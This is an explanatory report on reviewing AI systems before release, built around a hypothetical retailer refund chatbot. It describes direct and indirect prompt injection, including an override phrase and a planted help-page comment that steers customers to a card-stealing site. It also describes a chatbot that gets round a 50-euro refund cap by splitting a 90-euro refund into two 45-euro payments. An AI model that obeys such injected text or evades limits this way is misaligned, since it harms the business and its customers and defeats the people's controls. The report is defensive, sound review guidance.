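# Security and governance review of AI systems before software release

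## How software release review works, and the parts of an AI system

Release review is the checking that a company does on new software before users get it. A release may be a whole product or a change of a few lines, and some companies ship several a day. Each release must pass a series of checks called release gates. An AI system (a model together with the prompts, data sources, tools, filters and ordinary code around it) goes through the same gates, since much of it is ordinary software. It also needs additional checks, because some of its behaviour comes from a trained model that nobody can review line by line.

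### From code review to security sign-off

Code review usually comes first. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes code review, in which a person reads the code to find problems, from code analysis, in which a tool looks for them. The draft lets each organisation decide which to use. Microsoft requires both for its own products, and the reviewer can't be the engineer who wrote the code. This makes it harder for one person to release something harmful, by accident or on purpose.

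There is no consensus on how review should change when AI helps write the code. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relayed a Financial Times report that after a run of outages, Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied having such a rule. It said that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code.

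Automated tests run the program and compare what it does with what it should do. An online shop's test might put two 10-euro items in a basket and block the release if the total is not 20 euros. Booth and colleagues recommend testing how security features fail as well as how they work, and keeping a test for each vulnerability already reported so that the same error cannot return unnoticed. They also list fuzz testing, which feeds a program malformed input to check whether it handles it correctly. Penetration testing, where people attack the software as an outsider would, costs more. Their draft suggests it for high-risk cases if resources allow.

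Vulnerability scanning mostly compares the software's third-party components with public lists of known flaws. Other scanners search for passwords left in source code, or for servers with unsafe settings. A clean scan rules out only the kinds of flaw the scanner can recognise.

Security sign-off draws on these results and on a threat model, which describes the system's components, the data that moves between them and how an attacker could exploit either. Teams at Microsoft draw up the threat model during design and update it as the product changes. Before any release, reviewers check that it is accurate and complete, and that it includes a remedy for every risk the company considers unacceptable.

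### The production readiness review

A production readiness review checks whether a service is documented, monitored, secure and reliable enough to run for real users. The practice comes from Google, where site reliability engineers, who keep services running, used it to decide whether to take over a service from its developers. According to Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model*, the simplest version usually dealt with services that had already launched, and each takeover occupied two or three engineers for six to nine months. Reviewers checked, for instance, whether an update affected too large a share of the system at once and whether every user-visible failure triggered a suitable alert. Google considered the late start the main weakness of this model and began to involve reviewers from the design stage.

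GitLab, which sells a platform for storing code and building software from it, adapted the idea for GitLab.com, the version that it runs itself. GitLab's *Production Readiness Review* made a review compulsory for a change that met any of three criteria:

1. It added infrastructure components that depend on the GitLab application, or significantly altered existing ones.
2. It altered the application's architecture in a way that affects how the infrastructure scales, or how the application processes or stores data.
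3. It added or changed a service on which the application's availability depends.

All three concern infrastructure, data handling and uptime, and none concerns what a feature tells the people who use it.

The person responsible for the work wrote the review document and submitted it as a merge request, a proposed change that colleagues can comment on line by line and must approve. Each maturity level (experiment, beta, general availability) had one review, and the author extended the same document at each new level. GitLab's *Istio Ingress Production Readiness*, a review of a component that handles incoming network traffic, shows how the questions grew harder at each level. For an experiment, the author had to name the people who would be on call at launch and the top three operational risks, and explain whether the feature could be rolled back or switched off and whether it had only the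 access rights it needed. For beta, the author had to think like an attacker, list what could go wrong, and say whether they were content to proceed despite those risks. General availability required load-test results, written instructions for handling alerts, and capacity for short traffic spikes of at least twice the expected rate. The reliability, delivery and infrastructure security teams each reviewed their own questions.

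If a question did not apply, authors had to leave it in the document and write down why, so that reviewers could tell it from a question nobody had read. Some gaps could wait until after launch, but the author had to open a separate ticket for each one and explain why it was safe to go ahead.

GitLab described the finished document as a snapshot of what a team was deploying and of the discussion around it, and did not expect anyone to update it. Approval therefore applied to the service as it was at the time of review. A later change needed another review only if it met one of the three criteria or moved the feature to the next level. The author remained responsible for putting the service into production, regardless of who had approved it.

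GitLab's *Production Readiness Review (Deprecated)* states that the company retired that review in May 2026 and replaced it with the process described in *Platform Readiness Enablement Process (PREP)*. The old review covered only GitLab.com, and some features reached general availability before anyone had checked them on the installations that customers run themselves. *PREP Architecture* (pursultani, sarahwalker and a_richter, 2026), a design document for the new process, adds that the older checklists made it hard to trace a requirement to the evidence that a team had met it. Teams using PREP are asked to support every answer with documentation, implementation details or a tracking ticket. It is a little unclear how binding PREP is, because the handbook "strongly" recommends a completed assessment in one passage and makes approval a condition of general availability in another.

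Elsewhere the review may only be advisory. Alves (2025), in *Production Readiness Reviews*, describes running such reviews at several companies with two reviewers from outside the development team. The reviewers give the developers a list of risks with recommendations, and the developers generally decide what to do about it. Alves found that deeper questions revealed more. Developers could truthfully say that they set time limits on calls to other services, but when reviewers asked how they had chosen the values, teams often admitted to using the defaults. Alves also reports that colleagues largely regarded reviews before big commercial events as a success, because a review either found blind spots or confirmed that a service was well prepared. Since both outcomes counted as success, this is weak evidence that reviews prevent outages.

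### Staged rollout and rollback

After approval, a careful company releases software in stages. Microsoft sends a new build first to the team that made it, then to all employees, then to outside customers who have signed up for early versions, and finally to everyone else in phases. Each of the first three groups uses the build heavily for several days. If the build has a fault, engineers roll it back to the previous version. Rollback limits how long a fault lasts, but it cannot recover money already paid out or undo the exposure of data.

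Software can monitor a release as it rolls out. At Cloudflare, whose network carries web traffic for other companies, each team decides in advance how to measure success and failure, how to roll out the release, and what to do if it fails. The deployment system then rolls out the release in steps and automatically reverses it if any step fails, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025).

These gates can catch faults only in the changes that go through them. On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare's network suffered significant failures for about two hours and ten minutes, and on December 5 it failed to serve 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. Both times the trigger was a configuration change, which alters a program's settings but not its code. Cloudflare released code in stages but sent such configuration changes to its whole network within seconds. In 2026 it extended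 staged rollout to most of its internal configuration changes. That work caused an outage on February 20, when a change meant to automate a risky manual procedure failed (Cloudflare, 2026). This gap in review matters for AI systems because a company can alter their behaviour by editing a paragraph of instructions.

### One request through a retailer's chatbot

Suppose an online retailer adds a support chatbot to its website. The chatbot answers questions from the shop's help pages, looks up customers' orders and can issue refunds of up to 50 euros. Its users are logged-in customers, visitors who have not logged in and may only want to know how long delivery takes, and support staff who take over conversations the chatbot cannot finish. The retailer pays a supplier for access over the internet to a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to produce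 more text. The retailer did not train the model itself.

Suppose a logged-in customer writes that a 32-euro kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The retailer's application receives the message and identifies the account it came from. It places the message after the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. These instructions might require the model to discuss only the shop's products and orders, and to pass doubtful cases to a person.

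The application next performs retrieval, which means fetching documents or records and adding them to the model's input. It searches the help pages, finds the passage on damaged goods and adds it, along with descriptions of the tools the model may request. The context is all the input the model receives for one answer: the system prompt, conversation, retrieved documents and any tool results.

The application sends the context to the supplier, whose computers perform inference, which means running the trained model on this input to get an output. The first output is a tool call, a structured request to look up the order, and not yet an answer to the customer. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* stresses that the model only returns the name of a function, and the developer's program runs the business's code. Aalto University's *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation* describes that program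 as inspecting and validating the request before executing it, so the retailer can refuse the request at that point.

The retailer's code finds the order and returns the result. As OpenAI's *Function calling* explains, the application then sends the tool definitions, the original prompt, the tool call and its output back to the model. A second inference produces a request to refund 32 euros, and the retailer's code makes the payment. A third produces a sentence telling the customer the money is on its way. Before the customer sees it, an output filter checks the sentence, perhaps for card numbers or abusive language. The filter may be a simple pattern search or another model.

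One message thus required three inferences and two tool calls. The chatbot is also an agent because it chooses actions and carries them out through tools, though other agents work through far longer chains of steps.

| Part | In the retailer's chatbot | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Instructions on topics, tone and refunds | Retailer |
| Retrieval | Search over the help pages, and the pages themselves | Retailer |
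| Model | Reads the context; produces text and tool calls | Supplier trains and runs it; retailer chooses which model to use |
| Tools | Order lookup and refunds | Retailer |
| Output filter | Checks each answer before the customer sees it | Retailer; the supplier may add its own |
| Ordinary code | Chat window, login, assembly of the context | Retailer |

The retailer's engineers can read and change everything in this table except the model, which picks the words and requests the refunds. The supplier chooses the model's training data and decides when to withdraw an old version. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines also controls inference, but someone else trained the model.

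### Security assessment, governance review and quality testing

Before the chatbot goes live, the retailer needs answers to three questions, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

A security assessment tests whether someone can make the system do harm. The tester acts as a dishonest customer trying to get a stranger's address, or a refund for an order that never existed. A single successful attempt counts as a finding, even if many others failed.

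Quality testing checks whether the system does its job. The tester acts as an honest customer asking ordinary questions, such as how long there is to return a pair of shoes, and counts how often the answers are right. The result is normally a rate, and the retailer has to decide what rate is good enough.

Governance reviewers consider whether the company should release the system for this use and who is accountable for it. For example, they consider whether software should pay out money with no employee involved, and who deals with a customer it wrongly refuses. Test results inform the review, but a named person is responsible for the final decision.

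GitLab's current rules keep the three fairly separate. PREP treats quality assurance and security as separate categories, each with its own reviewers. GitLab's *Support for features in different stages of development* requires a completed security review before a feature reaches general availability. If the review is only partly complete, the company's executive group must approve the release, and if a critical vulnerability remains, the group must accept the risk in writing. The executives are accepting residual risk, the risk that remains after the company has applied its controls. To judge whether a risk is too large, GitLab asks teams to imagine that the feature is already at the next maturity level and the risk comes true. If the company would then declare an incident and rush out a fix, the feature is not ready.

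An AI system can do well on quality and badly on security, or the reverse. A chatbot that answers 99 out of 100 ordinary questions correctly may still give a stranger's address to someone who sets out to get it, while one that nobody can trick may repeatedly quote the wrong return period. The same error can also be either kind of failure, depending on its cause. Refunding the wrong order is a quality failure if the chatbot confused two kettles, but a security failure if a customer worked out what to type to get the refund. Better accuracy on honest questions may do nothing to prevent the security failure.

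## What standard release checks miss in an AI system

The argument for extra review starts from three assumptions behind the standard release gates: a test that has passed will pass again, data cannot act as instructions, and a program's behaviour changes only when someone changes its code. These assumptions hold well enough for an online shop's basket and payment pages. If they fail for a chatbot, it can pass every standard gate and still have faults that the gates could not detect.

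### Three assumptions behind the standard gates

Conventional software normally gives the same output for the same input. Two 10-euro items in a basket come to 20 euros every time, unless someone breaks the code. Some ordinary tests pass and fail at random, usually because of timing, but engineers treat that as a defect and fix it. A language model's output varies by design. The model calculates how likely each possible next word is and usually picks at random among the likely ones, so the same question can get different answers.

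Suppose the retailer's chatbot gives the wrong return period for shoes in one answer out of 50. If a tester asks about the return period once, the test will pass 98% of the time. Ten runs in a row will all pass about 82% of the time (0.98 to the power of 10). The retailer would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. If 10,000 customers ask the question, about 200 will get the wrong period.

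The retailer can reduce the variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the system chooses words. Patel, Boucher and colleagues (2024), in *A State-of-the-practice Release-readiness Checklist for Generative AI-based Software Products*, note that this makes outputs consistent but less creative. Variation in customers' wording is a harder problem, because a consistent answer to one wording reveals little about the answer to another, and nobody can list in advance every way a customer might ask about returning shoes. Microsoft considers the flexibility to handle varied wording part of the value of AI systems, so engineers cannot simply remove it.

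The assumption that data cannot act as instructions is just as basic. A customer can enter any name at checkout, and the shop's code will store it and print it on a label without executing it. When that separation fails, engineers have a reliable fix. In an SQL injection, for instance, a program pastes a customer's text into a database command, and the database runs part of the text as a command. Engineers prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database treats the text only as a value.

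A language model does not reliably separate code from data. The system prompt, a customer's message, a help page and an order record all reach it as text in one context, and any of them may contain a sentence that reads like an instruction. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) describes this blurred boundary as a challenge unique to AI.

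Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the simplest case, a customer tells the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and refund 50 euros. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in retrieved content or a tool result. Suppose the retailer lets customers comment on its help pages, and someone posts a comment instructing assistants to send anyone with a damaged item to a "refund site" that collects card numbers. When an honest customer later asks about a broken kettle, the application retrieves the page with the comment and the chatbot passes on the link, even though the retailer's code works as its engineers wrote it.

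Patel and colleagues suggest borrowing the SQL remedy by marking off instructions from inputs within the prompt. This helps, but the model doesn't enforce the separation as a database does. It reads the markers as text and has only learned to respect them, so it sometimes fails to. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to prove that no fixed set of guardrails (the rules and filters around a model) can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't measure how hard the remaining prompts are to find, so filters may still be well worth having, but it means that no security test before release can permanently establish that a system is secure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev's employer, presented the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems (NIST, 2026).

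Lastly, standard gates mostly run when someone submits a code change. Cloudflare's outages showed that a settings change can bypass them, and a chatbot can change in more ways than most software. The retailer's marketing team may rewrite a paragraph of the system prompt, or someone in customer service may update the help page on returns. Neither edit would have met any of the three criteria that GitLab's old production readiness review used to select changes.

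The supplier may also withdraw the model version that the retailer tested. In a preprint, Patel and colleagues point out that maintainers of ordinary software libraries try to keep new versions compatible with old ones, whereas a prompt written for one model may not work with its successor. They recommend testing every prompt on example cases before changing models. Suppose the retailer's system prompt sends "doubtful" refund requests to a person. If the old model classed one request in ten as doubtful and the new one classes only one in forty, the chatbot will start paying refunds that staff used to check, even though the retailer's code hasn't changed.

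### Whether ordinary security review is enough

A sceptic can accept all of this and still see no need for extra review. On this view, AI products mostly fail the way other software does, through weak passwords, missing access checks and forgotten servers. A company's existing review would catch these faults if applied properly, and working on exotic attacks takes time away from looking for them.

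McHire, a recruitment website that 90% of McDonald's franchisees used in 2025, is a strong example for the sceptic. Applicants chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai that collects their contact details and preferred shifts and gives them a personality test. In June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours looking for weaknesses. *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (ian.sh), their account of the work, reports that they tried prompt injection on Olivia and failed, apparently because the bot could give only preset replies.

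They then found a login link for Paradox.ai's own staff, entered 123456 as both username and password, and became administrators of a test restaurant. There they saw that each request for an applicant's record included the applicant's number, which was about 64,185,742 for their own test application. When they lowered the number, the site returned a stranger's name, email address, phone number and postal address, along with a token for logging in as that person. This fault is called an insecure direct object reference, which Communications of the ACM describes as letting users reach information by guessing or altering an ID, link or number.

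Together the two faults exposed the records of more than 64 million applicants, but Paradox.ai said in a statement quoted by Krebs on Security (2025) that the researchers viewed and downloaded only five chats containing candidate information. The company also said that, according to its records, no other outsider had used the account. The password stopped working within two hours of the researchers' report, and by the following night the company had confirmed that it had resolved the issues.

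Neither fault involved a language model, so extra testing of Olivia would not have protected anyone. A password policy would have ruled out the password 123456, and a tester with two accounts could have found the missing access check by using one account to request the other's records.

But the objection depends heavily on the checks being "applied properly". In February 2019 Paradox.ai announced that it had passed audits against two fairly demanding security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. It also had annual penetration tests, but they missed a test account that nobody had logged into since 2019. The company told Krebs on Security that at the time of the audit it did not hold its contractors to its internal standards. These reviews did not cover enough of the system. Reviewers of an AI product have to look at all of it, including abandoned accounts and administration pages that the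 chatbot's users never see.

One case is also not enough evidence that most failures are like it. Outsiders with a few hours to look are more likely to find a familiar kind of fault than a fault that appears in one out of a thousand conversations.

Scanners cannot detect some failures of AI systems. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines one such failure, a control incident, as one in which an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's policies or controls and that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. ("Super intelligence" here means AI, not a more advanced kind of system. US agencies now use the term because of an executive order, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as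 replacing "AI".) The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies find that control incidents raise new problems and also show the importance of traditional cybersecurity.

The retailer's chatbot could fail in a similar way on a small scale. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a broken 90-euro coffee machine. The refund tool rejects the request because it exceeds 50 euros. The model then sends two requests for 45 euros each, and both go through. Nobody attacked the system, no component has a known flaw, and the customer never asked for two payments. A code reviewer who had thought of split refunds might have spotted the gap, but a vulnerability scanner would miss it because it checks for known flaws. The retailer would most likely find it by running many conversations about expensive items and reading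 the tool calls. It could then fix the gap with ordinary code that caps the total refund for each order.

The objection is right about priorities. Passwords and access checks come first, since a fault there can expose every record at once, and ordinary code such as a refund cap limits what a manipulated model can do. But existing review is not enough, because its gates would miss two serious failures, the split refund and the malicious comment on the help page.

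### How published frameworks extend existing review

The main published frameworks add to existing processes rather than replace them. NIST's profile SP 800-218A (Booth et al., 2024) supplements version 1.1 of the Secure Software Development Framework, and companies should use the two together. The profile is for companies that produce models, companies that build systems on them, and organisations that buy those systems.

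Only one practice in it is wholly new. PW.3 asks developers to confirm the integrity of the data with which they train, test, fine-tune and align a model. (To fine-tune a model is to train it further for a narrower purpose.) The practice has three tasks:

- analyse the data for bias, tampering and signs of poisoning, which is the planting of malicious data by an attacker
- track where the data came from, and record when nobody knows
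- include adversarial samples, inputs that someone has crafted to fool the model, in training and testing

The profile also adds three tasks to existing practices. Developers should protect that data from unauthorised access, protect the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine its behaviour), and continuously monitor their development environments for suspicious activity.

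For the retailer, most of this is the supplier's work. Booth and colleagues expect this division and suggest an agreement recording who is responsible for each task. They also recommend retesting a model after retraining it or adding data sources. That might cover new help pages, but it would hardly cover an edited system prompt. A larger gap is that the profile doesn't cover the deployment or operation of AI systems at all.

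NIST has been planning documents that would help fill this gap. These control overlays are meant to adapt SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, to particular uses of AI (Waters, 2025, *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*). NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it instead circulated an annotated outline, in which it postponed the first drafts to the third fiscal quarter, ending in June, and planned to finish the series in 2027 (NIST, 2026). On October 20, 2026, NIST announced a new name for the project, but the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only a concept paper and the outline.

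The outline deals with predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants or forecasts when a machine will break down. Overlays for generative AI, which would cover the retailer's chatbot, come later in the planned order, and those for agents come last. All of them assume that an organisation already has NIST's standard controls for moderate-impact systems in place.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted the European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) on December 8, 2025. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Four of its 13 principles concern a system's design, five its development, one its deployment, two its maintenance and one its end of life.

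ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Under provision 5.2.5-1, developers "shall ensure" that everything they release to operators or end users has "been tested as part of a security assessment process". Under provision 5.2.5-2, the companies that run a system "shall conduct testing prior to the system being deployed", with help from its developers. The retailer adapts and runs an AI system, so it is both a developer and an operator by ETSI's definitions. Neither provision specifies the tests or sets a pass mark, and much of what would make the testing convincing is only recommended.

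| Matter | Requirement ("shall") | Recommendation ("should") |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests | Developers and operators | Independent security testers with skills relevant to the system |
| Outside suppliers | Assess the supplier; re-run evaluations on any released model before using it | Make sure the supplier follows the standard |
| Later changes | Extend the threat model to new or updated settings | Treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security testing |
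| Prompts | Keep an audit trail that covers how prompts are managed | Log changes to the system prompt |
| Running system | Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs for anomalies and unexpected behaviour |

The row on later changes matters most for a chatbot. A retailer that switched to another model would have to rerun evaluations, but one that rewrote its system prompt could arguably conform without repeating any security tests. ETSI also warns that AI systems will carry a higher risk even after a company has applied its controls.

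In February 2026 Microsoft described six areas it was adding to its Security Development Lifecycle, which already required code reviews and threat models. Threat modelling for AI and observability, the ability to see what a running system is doing, extend familiar work. The other four areas cover protection of sensitive data in an AI system's memory, the identity and access rights of agents, a process for publishing models, and mechanisms for shutting a system down safely.

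Microsoft also argues that a security policy falls short against real threats when teams treat it as a checklist to tick off mechanically. AI systems are flexible, so teams need room to adapt each requirement, and the field lacks decades of tested practice to draw on. Microsoft therefore wants policies to include examples of good work and explain why each mitigation reduces risk. Security staff and engineers would write the requirements together, test them on real workloads, and then revise them.

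This argument is persuasive for prompt injection, which has no fixed remedy. It is less persuasive for the faults at McHire, where a checklist item reading "no default passwords", checked on every account, would have helped more than a discussion of principles. Adaptable requirements are also harder to audit. Microsoft's announcement contains no data on whether its approach reduces failures, and it left practical guidance on the six areas for later.

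### An early release checklist and its limits for agents

Patel and colleagues had already tried to write a checklist, using what practitioners had published by September 1, 2023. They searched grey literature, which is material outside academic publishing, such as company blogs and conference talks. They collected 1,100 items from the top 100 results of a general search and from targeted searches on ten leading AI companies. They then discarded news, advertisements and anything that mentioned running language models in products without explaining how. That left 35 sources, which led them to another 30. The 65 sources came from 44 organisations.

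Two of the researchers classified a fifth of the sources separately, merged their categories, and classified the same sources again. This time they agreed closely, scoring 0.917 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score is a little inflated because they had already reconciled their categories on those sources. One of them then classified the rest alone.

The resulting list has 31 challenges. Reliability came up most often in the sources, but Patel and colleagues caution that companies may not write publicly about the problems they have. They also warn that the suggested solutions need further verification. The checklist therefore records what practitioners were recommending in 2023, with little evidence of what worked.

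The checklist's items follow the stages of development, from training a model to deploying a product. The retailer could skip the items on training and use many of the others. For example, the checklist suggests handling varying answers by generating several responses to the same input and taking the majority answer. It also recommends filters for personal data and, before deployment, penetration tests and red teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers to find failures.

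The checklist is less suited to reviewing agents. It lists external tools, along with splitting a large task into smaller ones, as a way to make a model more effective. A reviewer of the retailer's chatbot would have to add questions for a model that can spend money: which actions need a person's approval, whose access rights the chatbot uses, and how staff can stop it halfway through a task.

The item on adversarial input has a narrower flaw. It applies if untrusted people use the application, so a company whose only users are its own employees could reasonably skip it, even if its agent reads emails from strangers, which could contain indirect prompt injections.

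Attacks of this kind have since received much more attention. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems. It focuses on agents and includes a separate index of attacks on them. The draft is open for comment until December 18.

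## Which systems and changes need extra review, and who approves them

A company with dozens of AI features cannot give each one the close review that the retailer's refund chatbot needs. It needs a rule for choosing which features get extra review, a rule for when to reopen a review after a change, and someone accountable for the decision.

### Models, applications and uses

The company first has to decide what counts as one thing to review. A model is the trained program. An application is the product around it, including its prompts, data sources and tools. A use is what people run the application for and whom it affects. The retailer's supplier provides a model, the support chatbot is an application, and paying refunds with no employee involved is a use. If the personnel department used the chatbot to answer employees' questions about dismissal, that would be a new use and need its own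 review, even if the code did not change.

Products built on an approved model still need their own approval. The model's supplier can test whether the model helps people write malware, but it has never seen a retailer's refund tool, so it cannot test whether the tool checks that an order belongs to the customer requesting the refund.

The case studies in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) show how much safeguards can change between a model and a product. When Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1 without filters, adversarial prompts produced a limited number of harmful images. The team then added filters on prompts and images and tested again. Before offering the successor, MAI-Image-2, to outside developers, Microsoft ran further evaluations and tightened the filters on images involving children. The teams that built the models into Bing Image Creator, a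 consumer product, added their own safeguards. A developer who took the bare model and relied on the finished product's approval would have had none of these protections.

Some risks exist only in the application. Copilot Health, another Microsoft product, answers people's health questions using their medical records and wearable-device data. Its team worried that a user with calf pain might not mention a recent long-haul flight, which makes a blood clot more likely. A model could pass a test of medical knowledge and still give this user a correct but dangerous answer, so the team designed the product to ask follow-up questions.

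Reviewing the model separately is still worthwhile, because several products can share the results. At GitLab, a validation team checks a model's resource use and how well it scales. Each feature team then builds a test set for its own feature and remains responsible for its quality.

### Sorting by stakes

Sorting systems by stakes means asking what a wrong output could do before asking how often outputs are wrong. The stakes depend on who could be hurt and how badly, whether anyone can undo the damage, and whether the software acts before a person checks the output. They depend much less on how advanced the technology is. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 that no system is too technically simple to count as AI.

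Suppose the retailer is considering three systems. The simplest is a search box that finds the right help page and summarises it. It has no tools and no access to accounts. A wrong summary might make a customer miss a return deadline, but the customer can open the page and check. The standard gates and a modest quality test should be enough, provided that strangers cannot edit the pages. If they can, the search box could pass on the link to the fake refund site, as the chatbot did.

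The refund chatbot needs more review. Suppose it handles 2,000 refund requests a month and wrongly pays one in 100, for a total of 20 payments and at most 1,000 euros. The retailer might accept that loss, but the estimate covers only accidental errors. A customer who finds a wording that reliably produces a refund can use it again and tell others, so the retailer also needs a security assessment and a limit on total payments. The chatbot can also read order records, so it could reveal a customer's address to a stranger, which the retailer could not undo.

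The third system ranks job applicants. If 300 people apply for a post and the manager reads only the top 20 applications, the system has in effect rejected the other 280 people. The manager makes the final choice, but only from the top 20. Applicants who miss out on an interview because of a ranking error will probably never find out, so they won't know to complain.

| System | Serious failure | Chance of putting it right | Extra review |
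| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help-page search | Wrong return period | Good: the customer can check the page | Quality test; check on who can edit pages |
| Refund chatbot | Repeated false refunds; leaked address | Partial: money may come back, an address will not | Security assessment, quality test, limits on payments |
| Applicant ranking | Unfair rejection of many people | Poor: few applicants would notice | All of these, plus bias testing, independent review and a way to appeal |

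Governments disagree about the third system. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the EU law, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as high-risk. In the US, OMB calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to things such as employment. It presumes that AI used to screen applicants for federal jobs is high-impact. But in August 2026 the government's personnel agency told departments that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably isn't, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

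The disagreement is about whether the manager's ranking tool supports a decision or is a principal basis for it. The tool does both, because it supports the choice among the top 20 and is the only basis for rejecting the other 280. A reviewer should therefore ask what happens to the people the tool ranks low. Having a human decision-maker doesn't rule out high-impact status, because OMB allows a use to be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it.

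Every system should get an ordinary security review, even if it is in a low tier. McHire's chatbot could give only preset replies, so a reviewer who looked only at those replies might have put it in a low tier and missed the faults in the site around it.

### How Microsoft sorts its releases

Microsoft rewrote its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules for building and using AI, in the year to mid-2026. The new version has separate categories for models, developer platforms and finished applications. Core requirements apply to everything in a category, while scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as agents or products that hold long, personal conversations. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), systems with the most significant cyber capabilities, for example, face some of the company's most rigorous measures.

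An employee preparing a release answers a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to assign the relevant requirements. Factual questions are a sensible choice because an employee under deadline pressure can easily persuade themselves that a feature is "low risk", but is less likely to misjudge whether it can send email. The method still relies on honest answers and the right questions, and the company has added quality checks on how releases are sorted.

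Some releases also go to the Sensitive Uses programme, run by Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. A foreseeable use or misuse qualifies if it meets any of three criteria:

- It could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare could.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury. The company's example is a safety alert system in a factory.
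- It could restrict people's human rights, for instance through cameras that discourage public assembly.

The applicant-ranking tool clearly meets the first criterion. The refund chatbot does not obviously meet any of the three, but it might still qualify for Sensitive Uses review. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings for office workers, went to that review because of its agentic capabilities, which the criteria do not mention.

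The Sensitive Uses team and the company's red team began Cowork's review by listing its risks. They were most concerned about prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), harmful content and inaccurate work. The product team then built custom evaluations for these risks and added safeguards. For example, Cowork has only its user's access rights and must get the user's approval before it sends or modifies anything, unless the user's original instructions gave permission. Microsoft released Cowork to an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available to customers in June.

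Microsoft says the evaluations showed "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks. The case study gives no scores or baseline, so outsiders can't judge whether Cowork should have passed, though they can learn how the review proceeded. The case study should also have examined the exception for prior permission more closely. A user who writes "reply to everyone who is waiting for an answer" has arguably approved a hundred emails without seeing any of them.

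From July 2025 to June 2026, the company recorded more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. The Sensitive Uses programme has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019, nearly a quarter of them in that year. Nearly 30% of the year's cases were custom systems for particular customers.

The share involving agents is less certain. Microsoft puts it at more than 30% in its breakdown of the Sensitive Uses cases. A summary elsewhere in the same report gives 30% as the share of the nearly 2,500 generative AI releases. Both figures may be right, but Microsoft describes what it counted only for the first. The larger total is also a little ambiguous, since Microsoft describes it in one place as reviews conducted and in another as cases that teams submitted for guidance.

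Microsoft reports 2,500 reviews but does not say how many releases reviewers refused, delayed or sent back for changes, or how long a review took. The total therefore does not show whether reviewers stopped many dangerous products or approved everything. Microsoft states that uses in its "restricted" categories cannot go ahead, but not how often anyone proposed one.

### Which changes reopen a review

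An approval covers the system that the reviewers saw, and OMB's definition of a "significant modification" is a useful test for when that approval no longer applies. OMB defines the term as a change to an AI application, or to the conditions in which people use it, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The test depends on whether the old evidence still holds, so a one-line edit can qualify even though a large rewrite of the chat window may not.

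| Change | Example at the retailer | What to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version | The supplier retires the tested model | Quality and security tests |
| Edited system prompt | New wording on which refunds are "doubtful" | Refund cases and attempts at fraud |
| New data source | Customer reviews join the help pages | Tests for indirect prompt injection and leaked data |
| New tool | The chatbot can change a delivery address | Threat model, access checks, tests of the tool |
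| New user group | The shop opens in another country | Quality tests in the new language; legal review |

A new tool can make an existing weakness much worse. If a fraudster can trick the chatbot into treating them as another customer, the order lookup exposes that customer's address. Once the chatbot can also change delivery addresses, the same trick lets the fraudster steal the parcel. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* describes the review of one such addition, memory, which lets Microsoft 365 Copilot retain information about a user between conversations. Memory went through the Sensitive Uses process even though Copilot was already on sale.

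Offering the system to a new group of users is the easiest change to miss, because the software stays the same and checks on code changes don't catch it. Marketing or sales staff usually make this decision, so they need to know that it can reopen a review.

A lighter review makes sense for small edits. If correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt took three weeks, employees would save up their changes or bypass the process. But the author of an edit shouldn't be the only one who decides that it is small. Automatically rerunning the existing tests would catch some edits that were wrongly classed as small.

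ETSI leaves the same judgement open. Provision 5.4.1-2 recommends repeating security testing after a "major" update but does not define "major". Provision 5.2.4-3 recommends keeping a log of prompt changes, which helps investigators find out who changed what but does not prevent the changes.

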